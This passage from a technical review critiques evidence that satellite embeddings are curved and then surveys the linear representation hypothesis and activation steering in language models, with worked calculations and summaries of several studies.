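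They argue that both explanations lead to the same practical conclusion, that we should retrieve real embeddings instead of constructing new ones, but I think the conclusions differ. If local probes rotate only because rainfall correlates with different properties in different places, a better estimate of the rainfall direction might still give an edit that works everywhere. If the rainfall direction itself rotates, no single vector will work, and the direction of the edit has to depend on the starting place.

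The evidence for curvature begins with two ways of counting dimensions. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ along the principal components:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 64 if the variation is equal in all 64. For the whole country it was 13.3. The local dimension instead measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$. With $r_j$ as the distance to the j-th nearest embedding, the estimate from k neighbours is

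$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The average was 10.4 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100. Rahman and colleagues divide 10.4 by 13.3 to get a ratio of 0.78. They conclude that the space is "genuinely curved", because a flat space would give a ratio near 1.

A participation ratio that differs from the local dimension doesn't show that the embeddings are curved. Suppose deserts vary along ten directions and forests along ten different ones, equally in each. Both sets are flat and have ten local dimensions, but the participation ratio of the two together is 20. The two measures can also differ for a single flat cloud, because they treat directions of weak variation differently and the local estimate tends to be too low when the true dimension is high. The participation ratio also depends on the variety of places in the sample. Van der Plas, Bakermans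 and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, calculated it for AlphaEarth embeddings of British landscapes and found that it rose as they added places, levelling off below ten.

Rahman and colleagues also compared principal components and found an average absolute cosine of 0.17 between the first local component and the first global one. They call this barely above chance, which they put at 0.125. The correct chance level is 0.10, so the alignment looks a little less random than they suggest.

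A more important problem is that alignment can be low even in a flat space. If we choose neighbours by the closeness of their embeddings, they fill a roughly round ball in which all the strong directions vary about equally, so the first component is almost arbitrary. With ten equally strong directions, its average absolute cosine with any one of them is only 0.26, even though the directions have not rotated. In a flat space, the alignment should also rise as the neighbourhood grows and takes on the shape of the whole cloud. It rose from 0.15 with 20 neighbours to 0.21 with 2,000, which is compatible with both a flat space and one in which the directions rotate.

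The strongest evidence is that local tangent spaces, the sets of directions in which nearby embeddings vary, differed by more than 60 degrees between neighbouring locations in 84% of cases. But tangent spaces estimated from 100 points are noisy, especially in their weakest directions. Without a noise level for comparison, we can't tell how much of the angle is due to noise.

(The sphere itself is not the explanation. For embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in 64 dimensions, a fixed direction points off the surface so little that projecting it back on shortens it by less than 1% on average.)

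### Sixty-four weights from a hundred places

The local probes have a similar problem with noise. Each has 64 weights fitted to about 100 places. An ordinary regression of this size would reach an average R² of 64/99, or 0.65, on pure noise when scored on the places used to fit it. The ridge penalty lowers this by an amount that depends on the scale of the coordinates. The paper describes no held-out test of the local probes, so their R² of 0.93 may overstate how well they predict rainfall.

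Noise affects a probe's direction more than its accuracy. Suppose the embeddings in a neighbourhood vary equally in ten directions and have a tenth of that standard deviation in the other 54. Their participation ratio is then 11, close to the local average of 10.0 that Rahman and colleagues measured. Suppose also that rainfall depends only on the ten strong directions, with enough noise that an ordinary regression on 100 places has an R² of 0.93. Because the embeddings vary so little in the weak directions, the regression estimates the weights there poorly. The expected cosine between the fitted weights and the true ones is about 0.16.

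This is almost the same as the measured 0.14, even though the true direction never changes in this example. If the embeddings varied equally in all 64 directions, the cosine would be about 0.83. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights most in the weak directions, so the real effect of noise is probably smaller than in the first case. Finding out how much smaller would require refitting the probes.

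The coarse resolution of the environmental data reduces the information further. The paper describes 100 neighbours as covering 25 to 50 km, which is consistent with their being the nearest points on the map. The evapotranspiration data have a resolution of 11 km, so at the smaller end of this range 100 grid points share only about half a dozen distinct values a year. A probe with 64 weights can't learn much about evapotranspiration from so few values.

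Even without noise, the probe for a property can rotate between places while the property's direction stays fixed. Suppose wetness runs along (1, 0) in both Iowa and Arizona, while greenness runs along (0.6, 0.8) in Iowa and (−0.6, 0.8) in Arizona. The probes that read wetness exactly are (1, −0.75) in Iowa and (1, 0.75) in Arizona, and their cosine is only 0.28. They differ because each has to cancel greenness, which runs in a different direction in each place. Adding (1, 0) would still make either place wetter without changing its greenness, so the rotation of the probes does not by itself show that the wetness direction is curved or that vector arithmetic must fail.

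### A step that may lead back to the start

The nearest-neighbour lookup may explain why the measured changes were small. In the word analogy test, an unrestricted lookup usually returned one of the words in the question. Here the lookup may return the original place, and the paper mentions no rule to exclude it.

We can estimate how often this would happen. Assume that the 100 neighbours are the nearest embeddings and fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius R evenly. The standard deviation along any direction is then R/√12, or 0.29R. After a step of one standard deviation, the lookup returns a different place only if one lies within 0.29R of the edited vector. The expected number of such places is

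$$100 \times \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0004$$

The lookup would return the starting place in all but one of every 2,500 edits. With a step of two standard deviations, the expected number is 0.41, and the lookup would still return the starting place about two-thirds of the time. Any measured change would then be close to zero, no matter how good the direction was.

Steps can be longer with real embeddings than in this example. If the 100 neighbours are the nearest on the map, their embeddings are more spread out, so steps are longer and a lookup over the whole country is more likely to find a new embedding. Strong principal components also have a larger standard deviation than the average direction. But the data cover seven years, so even a new embedding may represent the same place in a different year. Its elevation and soil carbon, two of the six target properties,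 would not have changed.

Differences in step length also undermine the comparison between methods. One standard deviation is a longer step in directions where the embeddings vary more. Across the country, the first principal component has 17.6% of the variance and an average direction has 1.6%, so a step of the same number of standard deviations is 3.4 times as long along the first component as along an average direction. In the noisy regression above, most of the probe's weight lies in weak directions, and one standard deviation along the probe is about a fifth as long as one along a strong component. Principal components may therefore have beaten probes and random directions partly because they moved the embedding farther.

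How good the result is also depends on which standard deviation σ refers to. Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 400 mm across the country and 40 mm within a typical neighbourhood. A perfect edit of one local standard deviation adds 40 mm. If the paper's σ for the target is the national standard deviation, that is only 0.1σ, and the 0.073σ achieved by the local components would be quite good. The same figure would be poor if σ is local, because a perfect edit would then be 1σ.

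Missing data are a smaller concern. Only about 310,000 of the 700,000 rows that Rahman drew from the data had values for rainfall and air temperature. When a lookup returns a place with no rainfall record, the edit can't be scored.

### Telling the two readings apart

Rahman and colleagues have released the code for their experiments on the embedding space, so other researchers could add several controls without collecting new data:

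- Fit each local probe twice, on separate halves of a neighbourhood of 2,000 places. The cosine between the two fits shows how much agreement noise allows, and the cosine between local and global probes can be judged against it.
- Regress the embeddings on all 26 variables together, separately in each region, and compare the resulting rainfall directions. Unlike probe weights, these directions don't have to rotate when the direction for greenness does.
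- Exclude the starting place in every year from the lookup, give all directions the same step length, and report the change for the geographic baseline.
- Repeat the geometric measurements on artificial points from a flat, bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance as the real embeddings. Only differences between the two would be evidence of curvature.

If the regression directions agree across regions while the probes disagree, the variety of the Earth's surface explains most of the rotation, and a single wetness vector may work. If the regression directions disagree by more than noise would explain, either the embeddings represent extra rain differently in different places, or something outside the 26 variables changes along with rainfall.

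There is some evidence that satellite embeddings have directions that work more widely. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The paper applied it mainly to Tessera, a 128-coordinate embedding model similar to AlphaEarth. In embeddings of a large Californian fire, 32 of the 1,024 directions responded to burned land. Removing them cut the accuracy of a fire probe by 19 percentage points but did not affect probes for which way a slope faces or for trees versus grass. Removing 32 random directions had almost no effect on the fire probe. A set of winter wheat directions found in embeddings of the US Plains also identified wheat in Europe as well as it did in the Plains.

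This edit is cleaner than any that Rahman and colleagues achieved, but it was also easier, because fire is a distinctive event that leaves a visible scar, while rainfall varies everywhere along with many other properties. The experiment also removed directions instead of adding one, and it tested the result with a probe, so we don't know whether the edited embeddings resemble those of real unburned land.

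We would need matched pairs to settle the question. *PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) simulates satellite images of forests, because real observations rarely isolate one physical variable. It controls properties such as leaf water and canopy structure, and passes the images through three satellite models other than AlphaEarth. It still uses probe weights as its directions, but the same simulator could produce pairs of forests that differ only in leaf water, and we could then compare the offsets between their embeddings directly. Doing this for AlphaEarth would require access to the model as well as its published embeddings.

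An easier substitute is the offset between a place's embeddings from a wet year and a dry one. The slope, altitude and soil stay the same, so the two embeddings are close to a matched pair. Young and Keshav show that changes between years can be visible in Tessera's embeddings. In fields that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels where the corn direction was active fell from 82% to 5%, while it hardly changed in fields that stayed with corn. AlphaEarth may give a weaker signal, because it seems to smooth over brief events. Small fires in the south-eastern United States stood out clearly in Tessera's embeddings but barely in AlphaEarth's.

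Even offsets between years might not share a direction. A wet year can turn a desert green but may hardly change the look of a forest that already gets plenty of rain. The embeddings of the two places should then change differently, and the best edit for "wetter" would depend on the place.

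## The linear representation hypothesis in language models

The usual justification for editing a language model by adding a vector is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known version comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who propose that networks represent features of their input as directions. A feature is any property that the network picks out, such as the language of a text. If several features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the embedding is

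$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

with one direction d for each feature. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the last step, from strengths to embedding, has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues argue that representing features as directions suits the way networks compute. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weights, so a neuron can detect a feature in one step if that feature has its own direction. Reading a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers.

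A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. These features interfere with each other, because adding one slightly changes the measured values of the others. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, so adding one feature at strength 10 changes the measured value of a typical other feature by about 0.12. An edit can therefore change features it wasn't meant to change, even if the hypothesis is true.

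### All features or only some

According to Lee and colleagues, 11 new papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 did in 2025. They credit Lewis Smith with distinguishing in 2024 between a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, in which some are.

Researchers have found several counterexamples to the strong form, and one is enough to refute it. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it covers only some features, so its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Successes are also hard to generalize, because finding a direction for one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or other models.

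Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can also depend on how we describe it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing stones that belonged to the player about to move from those that belonged to the opponent.

Both results can hold for the same embeddings. Suppose an embedding contains m·v, where v is a fixed vector and m is +1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Turning a white stone black then adds 2v when black is about to move and −2v when white is. These offsets cancel on average, so the model has a direction for "mine" but no direction for "black".

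### One vector to read and another to add

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three claims about a property such as gender: the offsets of matched word pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the property, and adding some vector changes the property without changing others. The paper's main result connects these claims at the model's last layer.

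At that layer, the model has turned the text so far into a context vector λ. Each word y in its vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Comparing two words gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the offsets of all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one vector g, then λ·g measures how strongly the context favours female words over male ones. So g works as a probe without training on labelled texts, which can mislead a trained probe. For example, if French texts were more often about men, a trained gender probe could learn to rely on signs of French, but g could not because it comes from word pairs.

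Adding a vector k to the context embedding changes the log odds of any pair by the dot product of k with that pair's offset. To change gender alone, k must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every property that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such properties causally separable. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

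The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) from the wetness and greenness example show why g and k differ. This time, u is the step from a male word to a female one, and v is the step from English to French. Adding u to the context raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by u·u = 1, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by u·v = 0.6. Adding w = (1, −0.75) instead still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

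For places, u was the clean edit and w was the probe. Here they swap roles because u and v describe words, but the edit applies to contexts, which affect words only through the dot product.

### Finding the adding vector from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues look for a new way of multiplying word directions, called a causal inner product, that makes causally separable properties perpendicular. It uses a symmetric matrix M such that

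$$g^\top M h = 0$$

whenever g and h are the directions of separable properties. The vector k = Mg is then the one we need, since k·h = 0 and k·g is positive.

To find M directly, we would need the directions of thousands of properties. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its gender tells us nothing about its language. In symbols, if k and l are the adding vectors for two separable properties, k·γ and l·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary:

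$$k^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\; l = 0$$

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output word vectors. Since l = Mh, choosing M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns the left-hand side into k·h, which is zero as required. The adding vector is therefore

$$k = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} g$$

In the example, suppose gender and language are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and each has unit variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = uu^\top + vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = w$$

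Whitening divides the same step equally between word vectors and context vectors. Multiplying word vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and context vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2) leaves every prediction unchanged, and in the new coordinates the reading vector and the adding vector are identical.

The result depends on the assumption about the vocabulary. If gender and language had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give (1.33, −1.83) instead of w. Adding this vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1.33 but lowers those of "roi" over "king" by 0.67. (Turning a classifier's filter into a pattern has a similar weakness with correlated properties.)

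The proof also leaves one free number per property. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. For the mutually separable properties used in the proof, this choice affects only the length of the adding vector, not its direction, so it matters little for editing.

### Why the ordinary cosine is arbitrary

The model's predictions depend only on the products λ·γ of context vectors and word vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10, no prediction changes, but the cosines between word directions do. Training to predict the next word therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary cosines to reflect meaning. The causal inner product avoids this problem because its covariance matrix changes with the coordinates and cancels the rescaling.

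Any such stretching keeps parallel offsets parallel but may not keep perpendicular ones perpendicular. Whether a claim about directions still holds therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we regard as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) bases its classification on this choice and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in their criteria for when two representations are the same.

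### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used 27 concepts, most of them from BATS. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, gender, countries and capitals, and four pairs of languages. The number of word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronouns (he, his) to 63 for plurals.

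For each concept, they left one pair out, averaged the offsets of the others, and measured how far the left-out offset pointed along that average. They compared the results with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. True pairs were clearly more aligned than random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part (such as bus and seats), which had 13 pairs.

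Random pairs are a weak baseline for relations such as countries and capitals. Shuffled pairs, which the pairing consistency score uses, would have tested whether the direction depends on matching each country with its own capital.

Next, they tested whether directions found from word pairs can classify whole texts. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia contexts from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. This is good evidence that the French-to-Spanish direction transfers from words to texts, because the contexts were not matched and were not used to find it.

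To test edits, they used ChatGPT to generate 15 contexts that call for the word "king", such as "Long live the", and added the gender vector at increasing strengths. The log odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed nearly constant. The vector for capital letters raised the log odds of "King" and left those of "queen" nearly constant, and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither.

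They also checked which next words became most likely across the whole vocabulary. After "Long live the", the top word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second. The vector makes female words more likely in general, so the result of the edit depends on which of them fit the context.

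### Nearly perpendicular to everything

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of separable concepts in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular, which Park and colleagues take as support for their theory. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including where, according to the theory, it should not. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not separable.

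This weakens several of the results. In Llama 2, the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, which surprised Park and colleagues, although the causal inner product did clearly better. Gemma 2B looks like better evidence, because only the causal product reflected meaning there. However, whitening removes any direction that all word vectors share, so it could have had much the same effect on arbitrary offsets.

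The objection also applies to half of the editing results. After the last layer, the model only takes the dot product with the word vectors, so the change in log odds is exactly k·(γ(King) − γ(king)) times the strength of the edit. We can calculate it without giving the model any text. If k is nearly perpendicular to the offset, the log odds hardly change, but this would also be true for most random vectors.

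A random vector would not raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king", though, and random directions do not separate French from Spanish texts or align with left-out word pairs. The evidence that these directions exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the angles between them are meaningful.

Some of the remaining structure in the angles is also less informative than it looks, because it follows from arithmetic. The directions for concepts of the same type, such as verb forms, were not perpendicular to one another. The offset from "adding" to "adds" equals the offset from "add" to "adds" minus the offset from "add" to "adding", so these three directions cannot all be perpendicular.

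### Words that are not one token

The method needs pairs of words that are each a single token. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it can't use the pair "prince" and "princess" with this method. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that less than 1% of the words in a large multilingual dictionary are single tokens in most language models. They extend the method by representing a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors.

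Many properties have no word pairs. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) give truthfulness as an example, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They also point out that one pair can reflect several properties. Going from "king" to "queen" could mean going from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next one down. Averaging over many pairs should remove most of this ambiguity, because of these three changes, only the first also applies to "actor" and "actress". For truthfulness, which has no word pairs to average, Nguyen and Leng compare the model's internal vectors for contrasting prompts.

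### The day after Thursday

Days of the week are a clear counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the vectors for the seven days lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Months also lie in order around a circle, both in these models and in word vectors. Because a circle lies in a plane, Engels and colleagues still call the representation linear in one sense, and reject only the claim that each feature occupies a line.

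Two coordinates may describe two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude, for example, may be separate features of the same places. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle meets this requirement because each coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

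Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The offset from Monday to Tuesday and the offset from Thursday to Friday differ by three steps of 51.4 degrees, so their cosine is

$$\cos(3 \times 51.4^\circ) = -0.90$$

Adding the first offset to Thursday gives a point 1.69 from Friday, farther than Thursday itself, which is 0.87 away. Averaging the offsets doesn't help either, because the seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so their average is zero whatever the shape of the path.

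As with the months, a rotation works but adding one fixed offset for every day does not. We can change one day into another by adding the offset between them, but that offset depends on the starting day.

Engels and colleagues avoided this dependence by setting the coordinates directly. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" At the word "Monday", they replaced the two circle coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day.

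A model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using that circle for the calculation, as Feucht and colleagues found in work cited by *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026). GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral.

Gupta and colleagues found more encouraging evidence for vector arithmetic. They took excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, substituted each of the other six days, and recorded the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the text before the weekday mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days together. Within the plane of the circle, vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, but subtracting the average of each text's seven versions reduced this to 0.23. So a vector in this plane is roughly the sum of one part for the context and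 one for the day. The offset from Monday to Thursday is similar in different texts, even though the offset for "three days later" depends on the starting day.

Positions between the days on the circle seem to have no meaning of their own. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

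An equally long push along a direction outside the weekday circle changed the prediction by −1.8 hours when it went from "late" to "early" and by +1.1 hours when it went from "early" to "late". Time of day therefore has its own direction that we can add.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A rotation is one example of a linear map, which is more general than adding a vector. Adding b to an embedding s gives s + b. A linear map with an offset gives

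$$o = W s + b$$

where the matrix W can rotate the embedding, stretch it or discard parts of it. (Strictly, this is an affine map, and addition is the special case in which W changes nothing.) When we add b to the vectors for France and Italy, the difference between them stays the same. With a linear map, that difference becomes W times the original one.

In the earlier example, with France at (1, 1), China at (1, 2), Paris at (6, 2) and Beijing at (6, 1), no single offset takes both countries to their capitals. But flipping the sign of the second coordinate and then adding (5, 3) takes France to Paris and China to Beijing. With only two pairs, some map is bound to fit, so the map should be tested on countries that were not used to find it.

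Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues looked for such maps between a model's internal vector for a subject and its vector for the answer in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They computed the matrix W by averaging the model's derivatives, which measure how small changes in the subject's vector affect the answer's vector, over a few examples. They then counted how often the map gave the same answer as the full model. The map matched the model well for some relations, such as countries and their capitals, but not for others, such as companies and their CEOs, although the model had learned both.

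Adding a vector without multiplying by W gave poor results. The subject's vector and the answer's come from different layers, and the map may also have to convert between them, so this does not show that offsets fail within a single layer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by W alone worked nearly as well as the complete map for changes in word form, and concludes that the models encode these relations by multiplication, not addition. This does not conflict with the result of Park and colleagues, who found a common offset for the same kinds of relation among output word vectors at the last layer.

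A linear map calculates an answer and does not itself edit anything. We could use it to find an edit by looking for a change Δ in the subject's vector such that

$$W\Delta = o_{\text{Rome}} - o_{\text{Paris}}$$

If the map is accurate, adding Δ to the vector for France should make the model answer "Rome" when asked for the capital. This changes one fact about France, whereas adding a country-to-capital offset is meant to turn the vector for France into the vector for Paris.

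### Common facts and rare ones

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that how well a relation fits a linear map depends strongly on how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training text. This helps explain why capitals fit a linear map when CEOs do not. The association between frequency and fit held throughout training, so it was not just a sign that the model had become more capable.

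This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency is the cause. Results on word vectors give some reason to doubt that it is, since deleting every sentence that mentioned both "king" and "queen" hardly affected the analogy. Terms that often occur together may also each occur often and in informative contexts. Changing how often particular facts appear and then retraining the model would separate these explanations.

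Results also depend on how the map is estimated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation than the earlier work, training a map for each relation on 80% of the subjects and testing it on the rest. Each map ranked every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. At the best layer, the average reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Random guessing would score close to zero. Some relations that looked non-linear in the earlier work may therefore only have needed a better estimate of the map, though the average for companies covers several relations and can't be used to judge the CEO relation alone.

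### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "is the hypothesis true?" is not well defined. The examples above show why researchers have to specify the model, layer, feature and data when they make a claim about it. Weekday questions worked in Mistral but not in GPT-2. The Othello model had a direction for "mine" but not for "black". "Gender" can mean the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses' gender in another, and a direction for the first does not necessarily affect the second.

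The claim must also specify whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature is merely readable. Lee and colleagues accept that the model uses a feature only when editing the embedding produces the matching change in the model's output. Replacing Monday's coordinates with Friday's and getting the answer for Friday meets this standard for Mistral, but finding the circle in GPT-2 does not.

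Theory and practice differ most over the choice of layer. Park and colleagues' proofs apply only to the last layer, where a single dot product separates the embedding from the output. But Lee and colleagues report that probes and edits usually work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

They do offer a simple link between reading and adding that holds at any layer. If the same vector v serves for both, then

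$$(x + \alpha v)\cdot v = x \cdot v + \alpha \|v\|^2$$

so adding v always raises the reading. But this is also true of the wetness probe w, which lowered greenness by 0.6 for every unit of wetness it added. The equation leaves open what happens to other features, and whether the later layers respond to the change at all.

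## Steering language models by adding a vector

A steering vector is a property direction that we add to a language model's internal vectors while the model writes. To make one for formality, we run the model on formal and on casual texts, average its vectors at one layer for each set, and subtract the casual average from the formal one. Adding the difference while the model answers a question should make the answer more formal, and subtracting it should make the answer more casual. In symbols,

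$$v = \mu_{\text{formal}} - \mu_{\text{casual}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where h is the model's vector for one token at the chosen layer and α is the strength. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, so every later layer receives the edit.

Researchers often take the averages at a single position in each text. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, makes a vector for explaining by analogy. Half the prompts are requests for a technical explanation of a concept, and half are requests for an analogy. Xu records the vector at the last token of each prompt, after the model has processed the request but before it begins to answer. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a vector for changing language from the same questions and answers in English and in the other language. These are close to matched pairs, so most of what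 the two versions share cancels.

The best layer depends on the property. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for the language of the answer worked best at early layers and vectors for conciseness at middle ones. The right strength also varies by model. After rescaling every vector to length 1, Kang and colleagues settled on strengths of 4 to 8 for Llama models and 40 to 80 for Qwen models, where the differences between embeddings are much larger. Without rescaling, a strength of 1 moves the embedding by the average difference between the embeddings of the two sets of texts.

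That average difference includes anything else that distinguishes the two sets. If the formal texts are also longer, the vector will also partly encode text length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that this contamination can occur even when the model represents the property along a line.

A steering vector also depends on the word it steers away from. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) makes vectors that steer a model towards one word, such as "bank", and away from another, such as "lender" or "treasury". Vectors with the same target but different source words had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. Even this much agreement is weak evidence of a general direction towards "bank". If three points are equally far apart, the offsets from two of them to the third have a cosine of 0.5 because they end at the same place.

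### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input, using 40 datasets of questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. Each question has two answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the property. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's vectors at the two answer labels.

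They added the vector to chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the model's score (logit) for the other answer from its score for the answer with the property. Steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength, and it is positive if adding the vector makes the property more likely.

Steerability varied widely across inputs in every dataset. In several, it was negative for almost half the inputs, meaning that adding the vector made the model less likely to choose the answer with the property. Average steerability can still look good in such cases.

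The answer labels explain part of this. In some datasets, the vector worked much better when the answer with the property was A than when it was B, or better for "Yes" than for "No". Suppose that adding a vector raises the score of the answer with the property by 1 relative to the other answer, but also raises the score of A by 1.5 relative to B. The slope is then 2.5 when the answer with the property is A and −0.5 when it is B. If the two cases are equally common, the average slope is 1, but half of the inputs move the wrong way.

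Tan and colleagues had already balanced the A and B labels in the data they used to make the vectors. Balancing removes the average difference between A and B from the vector, but later layers can still turn what remains into a preference for one label. In other datasets, the labels explained little of the variation, and most of it remained unexplained.

To test whether steering vectors transfer between prompts, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, which were weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly,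 which is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But two models are a small sample, and *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three related steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models showed no improvement and some got worse.

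### Agreement among the offsets

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which vectors will work. They made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced vectors that had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often reversed. Vectors from different types of prompt also often pointed in different directions, so part of each vector reflected the prompt's wording.

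The average offset steered the model better when the offsets from individual pairs of texts in the training data had higher cosines with one another, as we would expect from the common direction condition. If many offsets have an average cosine of c with one another, their mean has a cosine of about √c with a new offset of the same kind, which is 0.71 when c is 0.5 and 0.32 when c is 0.1.

Low agreement also shortens the mean by the same factor of √c. Unless we rescale the vectors, a low-agreement vector therefore changes the activations less at the same nominal strength, and this difference in length may explain some of the association between agreement and success.

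Braun and colleagues also found that behaviours were easier to steer when the embeddings of texts with and without the behaviour were better separated. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute how generally this holds, citing a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which measures of this separation did not consistently match the results of steering.

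### Steering and prompting

The obvious alternative to adding a formality vector is to ask the model to write formally. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

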